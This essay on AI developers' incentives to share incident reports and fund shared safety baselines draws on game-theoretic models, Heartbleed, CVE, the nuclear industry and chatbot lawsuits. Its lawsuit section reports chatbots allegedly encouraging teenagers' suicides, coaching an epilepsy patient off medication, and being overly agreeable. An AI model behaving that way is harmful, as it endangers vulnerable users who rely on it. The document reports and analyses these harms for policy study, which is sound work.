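Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, start from a simpler game with two companies. All three worked at OpenAI when they wrote it. Let $p$ be the probability that the other company cooperates. A company gets $a$ if both cooperate, $b$ if it cooperates alone, $c$ if it alone defects, and $d$ if both defect. Cooperation pays when

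$$pa + (1-p)b > pc + (1-p)d.$$

Each of their five factors changes one term in this condition. The table applies them to incident reporting, using the payoffs from the five-developer example and assuming that the other four developers either all report or all withhold.

| Factor | Value in the example | What could improve it |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | $p$, the chance that the others report | Outside checks on whether developers report everything |
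| Shared upside | 2 if everybody reports | Reports that explain causes and fixes |
| Low exposure | −2 for a lone reporter | Anonymity, a safe harbour, or publishing on the same day |
| Low advantage | 4 for a lone withholder | Access for contributors only |
| Shared downside | 0 if nobody reports | Evidence that silence leads to accidents that hurt every developer |

Trust, the factor people mention most, is not enough to make reporting the better choice in a single round of the example. Reporting has an expected payoff of $4p - 2$ and withholding has one of $4p$, so withholding is better by 2 even if the developer is certain that the others will report. Trust starts to matter when something else changes the payoffs. For example, if an access rule cuts the lone withholder's payoff from 4 to 1, reporting is better when $4p - 2 > p$, so the developer must be more than two-thirds confident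 that the others will report.

Companies could earn some of that confidence by making precise public promises, but at least one has avoided doing so. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave a developer half marks for its commitment to share information with competitors and governments, because the text relied on phrases such as "may" and "aim to". A company that promises only to consider sharing can withhold everything without breaking its word, so its competitors learn little from the promise.

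The first company to contribute is the most exposed. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of an antitrust case can also deter developers, even if it is unfounded. Members of a confidential exchange also risk leaks. In January 2003 the security company Next Generation Software Services accused CERT, a government-sponsored centre for reporting software vulnerabilities, of passing the company's reports to third parties, and cut ties with it.

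The shared benefit of reporting depends on the type of incident. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* suggests that reporting systems may work better for risks that everyone who reports has an interest in reducing. An attack that works on every company's models is one such risk. Competitors have less interest in reducing the risk from a fault peculiar to one company's product, because they learn little from it and may win that company's customers.

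OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019) illustrates the shared downside with nuclear power. The Three Mile Island accident showed American nuclear companies that one operator could hurt them all, so they created and funded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which evaluates plants and shares the results within the industry. AI developers might need a similar shock, although Askell and colleagues hope that accurate information about the risks could have some of the same effect.

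Their analysis may be too pessimistic, as they say, because companies that meet repeatedly can reward and punish one another. It may also be too optimistic, because very fast progress could give one company such a large lead that it no longer needed the others' goodwill, which would make the game more like a single round. Models of AI races build on the same worry about speed.

Askell and colleagues also admit that the line between cooperating and defecting is often unclear. A developer can publish a report that describes what happened but leaves out the cause, and its competitors may well disagree about whether that counts as reporting.

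### Does shared information replace a company's own effort?

Companies might refuse to share even if reporting were free and carried no risk of lawsuits or bad press. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003) showed this in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* with a model of two firms. Each firm chooses its security spending to minimise the sum of that spending and its expected loss from a breach. Each firm also receives a fraction of the knowledge that the other's spending produces.

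In the model's simplest case, a dollar's worth of knowledge from the other firm protects a firm as much as a dollar of its own spending. If each firm would spend $10 without sharing, and each now shares half of what it learns, the formula has each spending $6.67 and receiving knowledge worth $3.33 from the other. Both are then as secure as before while spending two-thirds as much.

That saving is also why sharing breaks down. A firm that receives more knowledge spends less, and so has less knowledge to send back. Each firm therefore does best by receiving everything and sending nothing. If both firms can choose how much to share, the only stable outcome is that neither shares. Gordon and colleagues suggest that the exchange charge each member for the other members' losses, minus a fixed subsidy. This would give every firm a reason to protect the rest, but the exchange would have to verify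 what each breach had cost.

Shared information can leave a firm slightly less secure. In one of the paper's numerical examples, a firm cuts its security spending from 1.70 to 1.56 after it starts receiving knowledge, and its chance of a breach rises from 0.185 to 0.194 percent. The firm still benefits because it saves more than it expects to lose from the added risk. Its customers might be worse off if some of the damage from a breach falls on them.

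Gordon and colleagues had thin evidence. They cite a 2002 survey in which about 48 percent of respondents said their company notified nobody after a security incident. Less than 10 percent notified one of the industry exchanges that the US government had encouraged. These figures fit the theory, but fear of bad publicity would also explain them.

*The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion by taking customers into account. In its model, two competing firms choose how much to invest in security and how much security information to share, then set prices. Sharing increases demand because customers trust a firm more if it can draw on a competitor's knowledge. But sharing also risks leaking details of a breach, which would drive customers away.

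If the boost to demand is large enough, sharing and investment reinforce each other. When one firm shares more, the other responds by sharing more and spending more on its own security. Larger firms share more because they have more sales to gain. Firms with similar products also share more, partly because higher demand relieves the pressure to cut prices. Weaker price competition may be good for security, but it means higher prices for customers, and competition authorities could reasonably object.

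The result depends on the boost to demand. Gal-Or and Ghose find that neither firm would share anything if sharing instead reduced demand for the other firm's product. They assume, without testing it, that customers notice and value the exchange. Business customers with their own security teams might notice, but somebody choosing a chatbot seems less likely to check whether its developer shares incident reports with competitors.

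Whether shared information replaces a developer's own work probably also depends on the kind of information. In July 2026, OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic learned from the disclosure that there might be something to find, which made searching more worthwhile. This seems to be a case that Gordon and colleagues rule out by assumption and call unrealistic, in which knowledge from another firm makes a firm's own spending more valuable. A tested fix would be different, since other developers could copy it instead of designing their own.

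A warning, then, tends to add to other developers' efforts, while a remedy tends to replace them. If this is right, developers that publish warnings have less to fear from the free-riding that Gordon and colleagues describe, because the recipients may discover something and report it in turn, as Anthropic did within days. One episode is weak evidence for a general rule, though, and Anthropic may have had other reasons to publish.

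### What a contributor gains for itself

The five-developer example leaves out any benefit that only developers who report receive. If that benefit were more than 2, reporting would be worthwhile even in a single round. A benefit of 1 would have the same effect as cutting the cost of reporting from 3 to 2, so the required discount factor would again fall from 0.8 to 0.57.

Askell and colleagues think that such returns exist. They treat companies as caring only about profit, but describe this as a worst case that they don't find plausible. Safer products can attract customers, and people at AI companies care about their products' effects on the world. But these are reasons to build safe systems, which a company can do without telling anybody how an earlier one failed.

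**Customer trust** has the most research behind it, and much of that research gives companies a reason to hide their failures. Gordon and colleagues cite a study in which some announcements of security breaches significantly reduced a company's market value. Gal-Or and Ghose mention Egghead.com, an online retailer whose customers turned against it after a hack in 2000, which contributed to its bankruptcy. People evidently punish companies for failures they hear about, but neither paper compares companies that reported a failure with similar companies whose failure somebody else exposed, so we can't tell from them whether honesty benefits a company.

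Even when customers value safety, the developer that provides it may not be fully paid for it. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a developer that supplies a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. Competition generally leads the businesses to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits. But the developer may invest too little, because it has to bargain over its fees and doesn't receive the full value of the safety it provides. The model covers everyday errors, not catastrophes, and uses no data from actual contracts. If a developer can't collect the full value of safety from its own customers, it will collect even less for an incident report that mainly helps its competitors' customers.

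An advantage in **recruitment** could be valuable, since developers compete for researchers with ever larger pay packages, as Felstead notes. Askell and colleagues cite employees' public concern about the systems they build as a sign that staff care about more than pay. Some researchers may prefer to work for a company that admits its failures, but neither paper offers evidence that a record of publishing incidents helps a developer hire or keep staff.

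Indirect evidence suggests that organisations value **influence over standards**. LaCroix and Mohseni cite a survey that had found 84 documents of ethical principles for AI by 2019, and they report that several researchers see these documents as a sign that the organisations behind them want policy to fit their own priorities. The AI Incident Database also offers its sponsors a say in how it develops. A developer that reports many incidents might have some influence over what counts as an incident. It can also gain influence without revealing any failures, by joining a standards committee or publishing its own principles.

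**Forestalling regulation** is the incentive with the best evidence from other industries. Askell and colleagues cite research showing that companies sometimes regulate themselves to head off government rules. The results vary. The nuclear industry's institute has a better reputation than Responsible Care, a similar programme in the chemical industry. Askell and colleagues suggest this may be because a government regulator can monitor the nuclear programme and impose real penalties. Self-regulation may therefore work best when it does not entirely replace government regulation.

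Lighter regulation gives a developer little private return for reporting its incidents, because developers that withhold theirs benefit just as much. The same is true of avoiding an AI equivalent of Three Mile Island. Trout expects that avoiding one would protect the profits of all the leading developers, but he still regards their situation as a classic free-rider problem and thinks a government mandate could make the companies themselves better off.

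Regulators could turn this shared benefit into a private one by favoring companies that report over companies they catch hiding something. Otherwise, a developer has to weigh the full burden of reporting against its own share of the benefit, and that share may be much larger for some developers than for others.

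## Does a developer that depends more on a shared baseline invest more in it?

A developer's *dependence* on a shared baseline is how much it would lose if the baseline decayed. A developer that depends more on a baseline doesn't always invest more in it. In the simplest model, only the most dependent developer contributes anything. For some other baselines, the least dependent developer determines how much everybody contributes.

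### When contributions add up

Suppose that three developers, A, B and C, can pay for the upkeep of an incident database, and that only the total matters. Developer $i$ contributes $g_i$, the total is $G$, and $d_i$ is the developer's dependence. Its payoff is

$$d_i \ln(1+G) - g_i.$$

The logarithm makes each additional unit of upkeep worth less than the one before. One more unit is worth about $d_i/(1+G)$ to developer $i$ and costs it 1, so the developer is willing to add units until the total reaches $d_i - 1$, regardless of who paid for the existing units.

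| Developer | Dependence | Total it would pay for | What it contributes | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 9 | 9 | 14.0 |
| B | 6 | 5 | 0 | 13.8 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4.6 |

A supplies all 9 units. That is more upkeep than B or C would have paid for on its own, so they contribute nothing. A bears the full cost and gets just over half of the benefit.

The three developers would do better as a group with more investment. Another unit is worth $18/(1+G)$ to them combined, which exceeds its cost until the total reaches 17. A stops at 9 because it ignores what the next unit would be worth to the others.

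If B's dependence rises from 6 to 8, B would be willing to raise the total to 7 units, but A already supplies 9, so B still contributes nothing and the total stays at 9. The best total for the group rises from 17 to 19, so B's greater dependence only widens the shortfall. B starts to contribute when its dependence exceeds A's. At 12, for example, B supplies 11 units and A supplies none.

In *collective action* (2008), an encyclopedia entry restating his 1965 argument, Olson calls this pattern the "exploitation of the great by the small". The party that wants a public good most provides as much as it wants, and those who want less get the same amount without contributing. Olson adds that the result is less extreme when contributors also get a private benefit, or when the amount they want depends on their income. But the parties that want the good most still tend to contribute more than their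 share, as they have in military alliances and international organisations.

*On the private provision of public goods* (Bergstrom, Blume and Varian, 1986) presents a more general model, in which several people with different wealth can contribute at once. A small transfer from one contributor to another doesn't change the total. Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2020), in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, explain that the recipient's contribution rises by exactly as much as the other person's falls. Larger transfers can change the total because they change who contributes. Whether someone contributes at all therefore matters more than differences among the contributors, as it does with dependence in the example. Faias and colleagues also cite a result that in a large enough group only the richest person contributes.

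Free-riders can sometimes gain by paying a contributor to contribute more. Faias and colleagues describe a case in which two free-riders each give a dollar to the only contributor, who spends part of the two dollars on the public good. If that extra spending is worth more than a dollar to each free-rider, all three are better off.

If B and C simply gave A money, A would keep it, because A already has all the upkeep it wants at the going price. B and C would have to make their payments conditional on additional units of upkeep. Suppose A still pays for the first 9 units, and all three split the cost of the next 8 in proportion to their dependence. A pays 4.4 more, B pays 2.7 and C pays 0.9. This leaves A better off by 1.4, B by 0.9 and C by 0.3. But C would gain more if the other two went ahead without it, so the developers need an agreement that none of them can easily leave.

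If A could commit to contributing nothing before B decided, B would supply 5 units and A's payoff would rise from 14.0 to 17.9, but the database would get 5 units instead of 9. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* shows that, with two parties, letting one move before the other never increases the total contribution and can reduce it. A gains from committing first only if B depends enough on the database. If B's dependence were below about 4, A would rather supply the 9 units itself.

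### When the smallest contribution sets the level

Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that contributions to a public good don't always add up. For a weakest-link good, the smallest contribution replaces the total in the payoff above:

$$d_i \ln\bigl(1+\min(g_1, g_2, g_3)\bigr) - g_i.$$

C, with its dependence of 2, still stops at 1. Anything A or B contributes beyond that is wasted, so they stop at 1 as well. Raising the common level by one unit now costs 3 in total, because all three have to contribute, and is worth $18/(1+x)$ to the group at level $x$. The best level for the group is therefore 5.

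A level of 1 is the most the developers can sustain on their own, but they could settle at a lower level. If all three contributed 0.5, none would gain by contributing more alone. Hirshleifer found the same range of stable outcomes, but Varian considers the highest one most likely because everyone prefers it. Developers that decide one after another also reach 1, because each knows that the next will match its effort up to that level.

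Doubling A's dependence from 10 to 20 changes nothing here. Doubling C's from 2 to 4 raises the level from 1 to 3, and A and B then contribute 3 each, even though their own dependence on the baseline hasn't changed.

Unequal dependence has opposite effects in the two cases. The table compares the original developers with three developers who each have a dependence of 6, so that the combined stake is the same.

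| Dependence of the three developers | Total when contributions add up | Level when the smallest contribution counts |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 6 and 2 | 9 (best: 17) | 1 (best: 5) |
| 6, 6 and 6 | 5 (best: 17) | 5 (best: 5) |

When contributions add up, it helps to have one developer with a very large stake. When the smallest contribution sets the level for everyone, three equally dependent developers reach the best level without any agreement, because each knows that contributing less would lower the baseline for all of them, itself included. Hirshleifer concluded that this weakest-link rule generally reduces underprovision. Laboratory experiments support this. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) reports less free-riding under the weakest-link rule than under the others it tested. The rule helps little, however, when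 one developer barely cares about the baseline, as C does.

A and B have good reason to get C to raise its standard. Moving everyone from 1 to 5 would be worth 7.0 to A and 2.6 to B after their own costs, while C would lose 1.8. A and B could pay C to make the move and still come out well ahead, or they could threaten it with a penalty. So a developer that depends heavily on a weakest-link baseline has little reason to raise its own standard alone, but may have strong reason to spend money on raising other companies' standards.

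### Which baselines follow which rule

The upkeep of a database fits the first model well, since a dollar from one donor pays for as much editing as a dollar from another. Incident reports fit it less well, because even if A reported all its failures, the database would still contain nothing about C's, which only C may know about. A developer already knows about its own failures, so it depends mainly on other companies' reports. That dependence gives it a reason to report mainly when its own reports keep the others reporting, as in the repeated game with five developers.

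For a flaw that affects every company's models, one clear write-up may be enough. This resembles Hirshleifer's best-shot rule, under which only the largest contribution counts, as when several people search for something that only one of them needs to find. He found that underprovision is worst under this rule. A company may wait for a competitor to do the work, or several may investigate the same flaw without knowing about one another.

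The industry's reputation comes closest to the weakest-link rule, at least if the public can't tell careful developers from careless ones. Deployment norms can follow either pattern. A shared method for testing models gets better as more companies improve it, but one disastrous release by a company that skipped its tests could discredit everyone else's testing.

### Relying on a baseline and doing less

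A company may do little safety work of its own because it relies on other people's. That reliance doesn't prove that the company would lose much if the work stopped. It might be able to do the work itself at moderate expense, in which case its dependence is no greater than that expense.

Tsoy models this kind of replacement with one AI provider that serves several competing businesses. The provider first decides how much safety training to give its language model, which benefits all the businesses. It then bargains with each business over the access fee. Before competing for customers, each business can add safety training that benefits only itself. Tsoy assumes that the businesses have similar costs and that only they suffer when the model misbehaves, through a damaged reputation or a fine. The provider cares about safety because it can charge more for a safer model.

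Let $k_m$ be the amount of safety training that a business would pay for if the provider did none, and $n$ the provider's amount. The business then adds

$$k = \max(0,\ k_m - n^{\rho}),$$

where $\rho$ is a number between 0 and 1 that reflects how well the provider's general training carries over to the business's particular task. Suppose that a travel agency wants 100 training examples' worth of safety and that $\rho$ is 0.5. If the provider uses 1,600 examples, they do the work of 40 specialised ones and the agency adds 60. If the provider uses 4,900, the agency adds 30. From 10,000 upwards it adds nothing.

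The business cuts its own effort by exactly as much as it receives, so it never ends up less safe than before. This is more reassuring than Gordon and colleagues' finding that a firm's computer security could end up slightly weaker. It is less reassuring about who will maintain the shared part. An agency that adds nothing looks completely dependent on the provider, but if the provider stopped, the agency could go back to supplying 100 examples itself. It would therefore pay no more to keep the provider's training going than it would cost to replace it.

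The businesses would often gain as a group by paying the provider to do more, but Tsoy finds that their separate negotiations don't achieve this. The provider may invest too little because each business bargains over its fee only for itself. Having more customers encourages the provider to invest more, because the same training earns fees from more businesses, and it may do so much that the businesses add nothing.

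The model leaves out catastrophes, which would also harm people who are not customers of the provider or the businesses. Unless the companies had to pay for that harm, they would not consider it when bargaining, so the shortfall would probably be larger.

Companies could also use better shared safety knowledge to move faster. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models AI companies that race for a prize while each adds to a danger they all face. When safety work becomes more effective, the companies put more of their computing power into research, in one case raising the share from 50 to 61 percent. The faster race cancels 26 to 34 percent of the safety gain, so a company that depended on shared safety knowledge would be using part of that gain to take risks that affect everyone else.

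### OpenSSL before and after Heartbleed

OpenSSL is free software that many websites use to encrypt their traffic. In April 2014 researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a bug in OpenSSL that let attackers read parts of a server's memory, including passwords and encryption keys. Many companies that relied on OpenSSL earned far more than its maintenance would have cost, so on the first model at least one of them should have been maintaining it before then.

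*The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (2020) counts only 51 authors who changed OpenSSL's code in the 197 months before the Heartbleed bug, compared with 554 in the 68 months after it. Changes rose from about 60 a month to about 195. Of the 554 later authors, 331 made only one change, so the number of authors greatly overstates how widely the work spread.

In April 2014, website operators presumably became more aware of how much they depended on encryption and how few people were maintaining it, although their dependence hadn't suddenly increased. The payoff above assumes that every developer knows the total contribution. A company that wrongly believes others are already doing plenty has no reason to step in, however dependent it is. For AI, this is another argument for showing who maintains a baseline and how much they do.

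The figures don't show who paid the new authors. If they were mostly volunteers, Heartbleed attracted public-spirited programmers, and we learn little about how dependent companies respond. More changes to the code also don't necessarily make it safer. The case is reasonable evidence that a shock can draw people to a neglected baseline, but weaker evidence that the most dependent companies are the ones that respond.

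### The CVE funding scare

CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, had a clearer main contributor. MITRE ran it with US government money, and security teams worldwide used it for free. On 15 April 2025, MITRE warned the catalogue's board that its contract would expire the next day. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency then extended the contract by eleven months.

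This looks much like A paying for everything while B and C contribute nothing. Many software companies do contribute in another way, by assigning catalogue numbers to vulnerabilities in their own products. They benefit privately from this work because it gives them some control over how the catalogue describes those vulnerabilities. Paying for the central staff and servers brings no such benefit.

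If A had dropped out of the example, B would have supplied 5 units, so the baseline would have shrunk but not disappeared. The CVE scare didn't show whether the companies and governments that used the catalogue would have done the same, because the agency resumed payment almost at once and nobody else had to replace its money. Some board members did announce a nonprofit foundation that could take over the catalogue, which suggests that other parties start organising when they can no longer count on the main contributor. The eleven-month extension also left open who should pay in the long run.

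### How nuclear operators turned dependence into contribution

American nuclear operators had a weakest-link problem after Three Mile Island, because the public and regulators reacted against the whole industry. Trout, drawing on Joseph Rees's history of the American industry, writes that the operators realised they were "hostages of each other". Japan had a more extreme version of the problem after the Fukushima accident of 2011, when nearly all of its reactors stood idle for several years.

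Depending on a shared reputation doesn't automatically make an industry safer. When the owner of the Three Mile Island plant sued the manufacturer, damaging information about both companies began to come out. Other plant owners pressed the two to settle, and the case ended abruptly. These owners all depended on the industry's good name, which gave them a reason to keep its failures out of the news as well as to prevent them. AI developers that share a reputation could have the same mixed motives about a public incident database.

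The operators' lasting response was the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). After inspecting a plant, INPO gives the operator a report card and recommendations. According to Trout, it relies mainly on peer pressure. An operator with a poor report card has to face other operators who know that an accident at its plant could ruin them.

Inspection also makes slacking easier to detect, and undetected slacking was the weak point of the repeated game with five developers. INPO can identify the weakest plant without waiting for an accident or a leak.

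Insurance later added a financial penalty. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer owned by its policyholders, covers only operators that belong to INPO. INPO's inspections now affect the premium, so a careless operator pays for some of its carelessness through higher premiums, even before an accident.

The three-developer example shows why this can work. C stops at 1 because the next unit would cost it more than it gains. If C's premium fell by two-thirds of a unit for every unit it contributed, C would continue until the level reached 5, the best level for the group, even though it cared no more about the industry's reputation than before. The discount would total 3.3, and A and B would gain 9.6 between them from the higher level, so they could fund the discount and still be better off.

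Insurance alone doesn't seem to have been enough, since another company, American Nuclear Insurers, was already covering operators for harm to third parties before Three Mile Island. Trout takes this as a sign that mutual insurers are better at solving collective problems, because the operators who own them bear one another's losses. But the operators had also just been through an accident and had a more alarmed government watching them, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. Trout also acknowledges that American Nuclear Insurers may have prevented other accidents.

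The government's power over licences supported the industry's self-regulation. INPO once got a plant owner's chief executive and chief operating officer dismissed by leaking damaging information to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Trout also cites the argument that self-regulation lasted because stricter rules were always a threat.

AI developers would find parts of this harder to copy. Most nuclear operators of the time sold electricity in separate territories, so helping a weak operator didn't strengthen a rival. An AI developer that helps a careless competitor may lose sales to it. Reactors also stay in one place and change slowly, which makes them easier to inspect than models that developers update every few months.

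*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two competing AI companies that would both permanently lose their profits in a disaster. The risk of disaster begins once their technology passes a safety threshold, which rises at a fixed pace. When the companies are level with each other, both pause if they are slightly above the threshold but race if they are far above it. One likely reason is that the paper assumes each further step adds no more risk than the previous one, so a company already in great danger has little to lose by taking another. On these assumptions, even companies that depend completely on avoiding a disaster pause only if they are still close to the threshold.

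### Which AI developers depend most?

Nobody has measured how much each AI developer depends on shared baselines, so any ranking of developers by dependence is an inference. The answer probably differs from one baseline to another.

The developers that depend most on the industry's reputation are probably those that sell little besides AI, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. A public backlash could threaten their survival, whereas Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta have other businesses to fall back on. The difference may be smaller than it looks, because these larger companies have invested heavily in AI and could lose much of that money.

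Small developers without large safety teams probably use shared knowledge about failures the most. A large developer can run more tests and has far more records of its own models' behavior, so it has a better substitute for the public record. But the baseline may still be worth more money to large developers because they have more at stake, and in the first model a developer contributes according to that monetary value.

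That model offers one explanation for why large developers have not paid for the AI Incident Database. Grants and donated staff may already supply more than any single developer would buy for itself, in which case even a developer that found the database quite useful would contribute nothing. But developers would also contribute nothing if they hardly valued it. We could tell the difference if the grants stopped, because a developer that valued the database would then have a reason to step in, as B does when A drops out.

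The database's search for sponsors among compliance companies fits the theory better, since a public record of AI failures is probably worth more to them than to most developers. But one sponsor on a one-year trial is not much evidence, and sponsorship also brings private benefits.

Platforms that host other companies' models are a different case, because much of their risk comes from what others do. Hugging Face, which helped draft the proposed SAFE exchange after OpenAI's models reached its systems, could not have prevented that incident by testing its own models more carefully. Like A in the weakest-link example, it has reason to invest in rules for other companies.

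The least dependent developers are harder to identify. They might include a company whose customers care little about safety, or one so short of money that it expects to fail unless it releases something quickly. If the industry's reputation is a weakest-link good, such a developer determines how much protection the others' efforts can provide. It may well be outside the Frontier Model Forum, whose members would then have a selfish reason to help pay for an outsider's safety work.

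## How do harms to users differ from harms to shared resources?

A *user harm* falls on people who use a developer's product, while a *shared harm* damages a shared resource, such as public trust, volunteers' time or a channel for reporting flaws. A developer that hardly depends on the industry's reputation may still take good care of its customers, because they can sue it or take their business elsewhere. The volunteers who maintain free software have much less power over the developer.

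Suppose a precaution costs a developer 20 and prevents harm of 100. If the harm would fall on users, the developer would bear 60 of it through lawsuits and lost sales, so the precaution leaves it 40 better off. If the harm would fall on a shared resource, the developer would bear only 5, so the precaution leaves it 15 worse off. The developer therefore takes the precaution only in the first case, although society would gain 80 in both.

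The table shows one way in which these invented figures could arise.

| | User harm | Shared harm |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that somebody traces the harm to the developer | 80% | 10% |
| What the developer then pays | 50 | 30 |
| Lost sales, or the developer's own loss from the damaged resource | 20 | 2 |
| What the developer expects to bear | 60 | 5 |

In the shared case, the precaution would become worthwhile if the chance of tracing the harm rose above 60 percent. The incentive to protect users can also disappear. If the developer bore the loss of 60 five years later and discounted it by a fifth each year, it would count that loss as slightly less than 20 today. A company with only 15 left to lose would ignore the other 45.

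Suppose that ten developers each cause the shared harm, and that each bears 5 of the damage done by every one of them. If all ten took the precaution, each would pay 20 and avoid 50. But each developer's own precaution spares it only 5, so each would still do better by leaving the precaution to the others, which is the free-rider problem again. With only three developers, each would avoid just 15, so even an agreement that all three kept would cost them more than it saved them. Outsiders, who have no part in the agreement, would bear the other 85 of each harm.

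The two kinds of harm usually differ in these ways:

| | Harm to users | Harm to a shared resource |
|---|---|---|
| Who is hurt? | Particular people, whose families may speak for them | Many people, most of them only slightly |
| Can anyone trace the cause? | Often, through saved conversations, though companies dispute what caused the harm | Seldom, because several companies' models may have contributed |
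| Who can sue or leave? | Users can do both | Few people lose enough to sue, and leaving may add to the damage |
| How soon does it show? | Often within months | Often only when somebody gives up |
| Can anyone repair it? | Money covers some losses, but nothing reverses a death | Fixing the product doesn't bring back trust or volunteers |

### What the chatbot lawsuits changed

Character.AI runs an app where people talk to chatbots that play invented or famous characters. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, who died by suicide after forming a deep attachment to its chatbots. Her complaint alleged that the company lacked proper safeguards and did not respond adequately when he wrote about harming himself. Other families then filed suits.

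About a year later, Character.AI stopped letting people under 18 have back-and-forth conversations with its chatbots. In January 2026 it settled Garcia's case and four others (Duffy, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*, 2026). Google and Character.AI's two founders, also defendants, joined the settlement. Google had rehired the founders in a $2.7 billion deal shortly before Garcia sued (Harrison Dupré, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, 2026). The lawsuits therefore reached a much richer company than the one that ran the app.

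The publicized cases also prompted California politicians to pass bills on chatbot safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets* (2026). Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, citing "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that the company also told the court that high development costs had caused its failure, so the lawsuits were probably one cause among several. Character.AI has more than $50 million in debt and now resembles the company in the example that has little left to lose.

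On 13 and 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general and several private plaintiffs filed thirteen complaints against OpenAI (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The states mainly accuse the company of claiming that its products were safe when they were harmful, especially to children. Florida had filed a similar suit in June.

Saved conversations make it fairly easy to show what a chatbot told someone, but it is harder to show that its words caused a death. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, allege that ChatGPT encouraged him. OpenAI replied that his own misuse of ChatGPT had caused or contributed to the harm, according to the Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. Courts have not settled how much of such a harm a developer must pay for.

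OpenAI also introduced new safety measures for young users after the first lawsuits, and in February 2026 it removed GPT-4o, which critics considered too agreeable, from the consumer version of ChatGPT. The timing suggests that the lawsuits mattered, but OpenAI also faced bad press and possible legislation, and companies replace old models anyway. Character.AI's ban on open-ended chats for minors is clearer evidence of the lawsuits' influence, because it took a main feature away from the group at the centre of the lawsuits.

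Most people harmed by AI get far less attention. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examined the 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database as of March 2025. Only 48 had a report tagged as a response, and only five reports were official statements volunteered by a responsible company. The same organisation had developed and deployed the system in almost 45 percent of all incidents, but in only 33 percent of those with a response, which suggests that clear responsibility doesn't guarantee a response. The data come from press reports and predate most of the lawsuits against OpenAI, so companies may respond more often now.

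Companies seem to respond more readily to organisations than to individuals. Richards and colleagues note that Microsoft published a blog post after its chatbot Tay posted racist messages in 2016, but opened an official investigation within a month of a later incident that harmed an organisation. Character.AI likewise removed chatbots that impersonated Disney characters after Disney sent it a cease-and-desist letter.

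A lawsuit over the death of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old woman with epilepsy, draws a similar contrast. Her parents point out in their complaint that OpenAI's public rulebook for its models treats refusing to reproduce copyrighted text as a firm rule, while its guidance on medical advice has lower authority, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. One explanation is that publishers have lawyers ready to sue. Another is that copied text is easier to define than dangerous medical advice, and a flat ban on medical advice would deprive people of useful information.

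### When the press makes safety pay

Bad press can cost a company sales even if nobody sues. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) models this with simulated users and developers. A developer chooses whether to pay extra for a safe product. Users can adopt every product, adopt none, or follow the recommendation of one of two news outlets. One outlet investigates and charges for its work, while the other is free but no more accurate than chance.

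Let $q$ be the chance that the investigating outlet is right, $g$ the share of users who follow it, $b$ the developer's income from each user who adopts, and $c$ the extra cost of safety. The outlet recommends a safe product with probability $q$ and an unsafe one with probability $1-q$. Safety therefore pays when

$$g(2q-1)b > c.$$

Suppose that $b$ is 10 and $c$ is 3. If the outlet is right 90 percent of the time, making the product safe raises adoption among the outlet's followers from 10 to 90 percent, which is worth 8 per follower to the developer. The developer therefore makes the product safe if more than 37.5 percent of users follow the outlet. If the outlet is right only 60 percent of the time, safety is worth 2 per follower, and the developer chooses the unsafe product even if every user follows the outlet.

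In the simulations, safe development also breaks down when safety or reliable news costs too much. Reliable news can reduce its own audience, because once nearly all products are safe, people who adopt every product do better than people who pay for the news. If enough people stop following it, developers can cut safety without losing many customers.

The model contains no data on real companies, but Correia da Fonseca and colleagues give some examples. In May 2024, a Google search feature suggested adding glue to pizza sauce. The answer spread on social media and then in the press, and Google improved the feature. Anyone could see that the answer was wrong, so the press could report on it accurately without investigating. The paper also cites research linking overly optimistic coverage with greater adoption of unsafe products, the opposite of what regulation is meant to achieve.

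### Why safety can decay once users stop checking

*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) studies repeated interactions between the same users and developers. It defines trust as checking less often. Checking, such as verifying a chatbot's answer or reading an audit of the company, takes time.

In one of the paper's examples, a developer earns 4 in each round that someone uses its product. Safety costs it 0.5 per round, and the penalty for an unsafe product is only 0.1. Some users check every round and leave after the first unsafe round. Over ten rounds, a safe developer earns 3.5 per round from such a user, while an unsafe one earns 3.9 once and nothing afterwards, an average of 0.39 per round. The unsafe developer earns 3.9 every round from a user who never checks.

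If the only users were those who check whether products are safe and those who never check, developers would earn more by cutting safety once about 89 percent of users never checked. Until then, the users who check protect everyone else. But checking takes effort, so as long as products are safe, users who don't check do better, and others copy them. Users can thus free-ride on one another's vigilance much as developers free-ride on one another's incident reports. Eventually, so few users check that developers who cut safety earn more than those who don't.

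The outcome depends on the cost of checking. When it is low, users keep checking and developers keep their products safe. When it is 0.5 per round, the simulated population swings between safe and unsafe periods, because unsafe products lead some users to start checking again. When it is 1, most users at first trust everything, developers exploit them, and users then abandon the technology.

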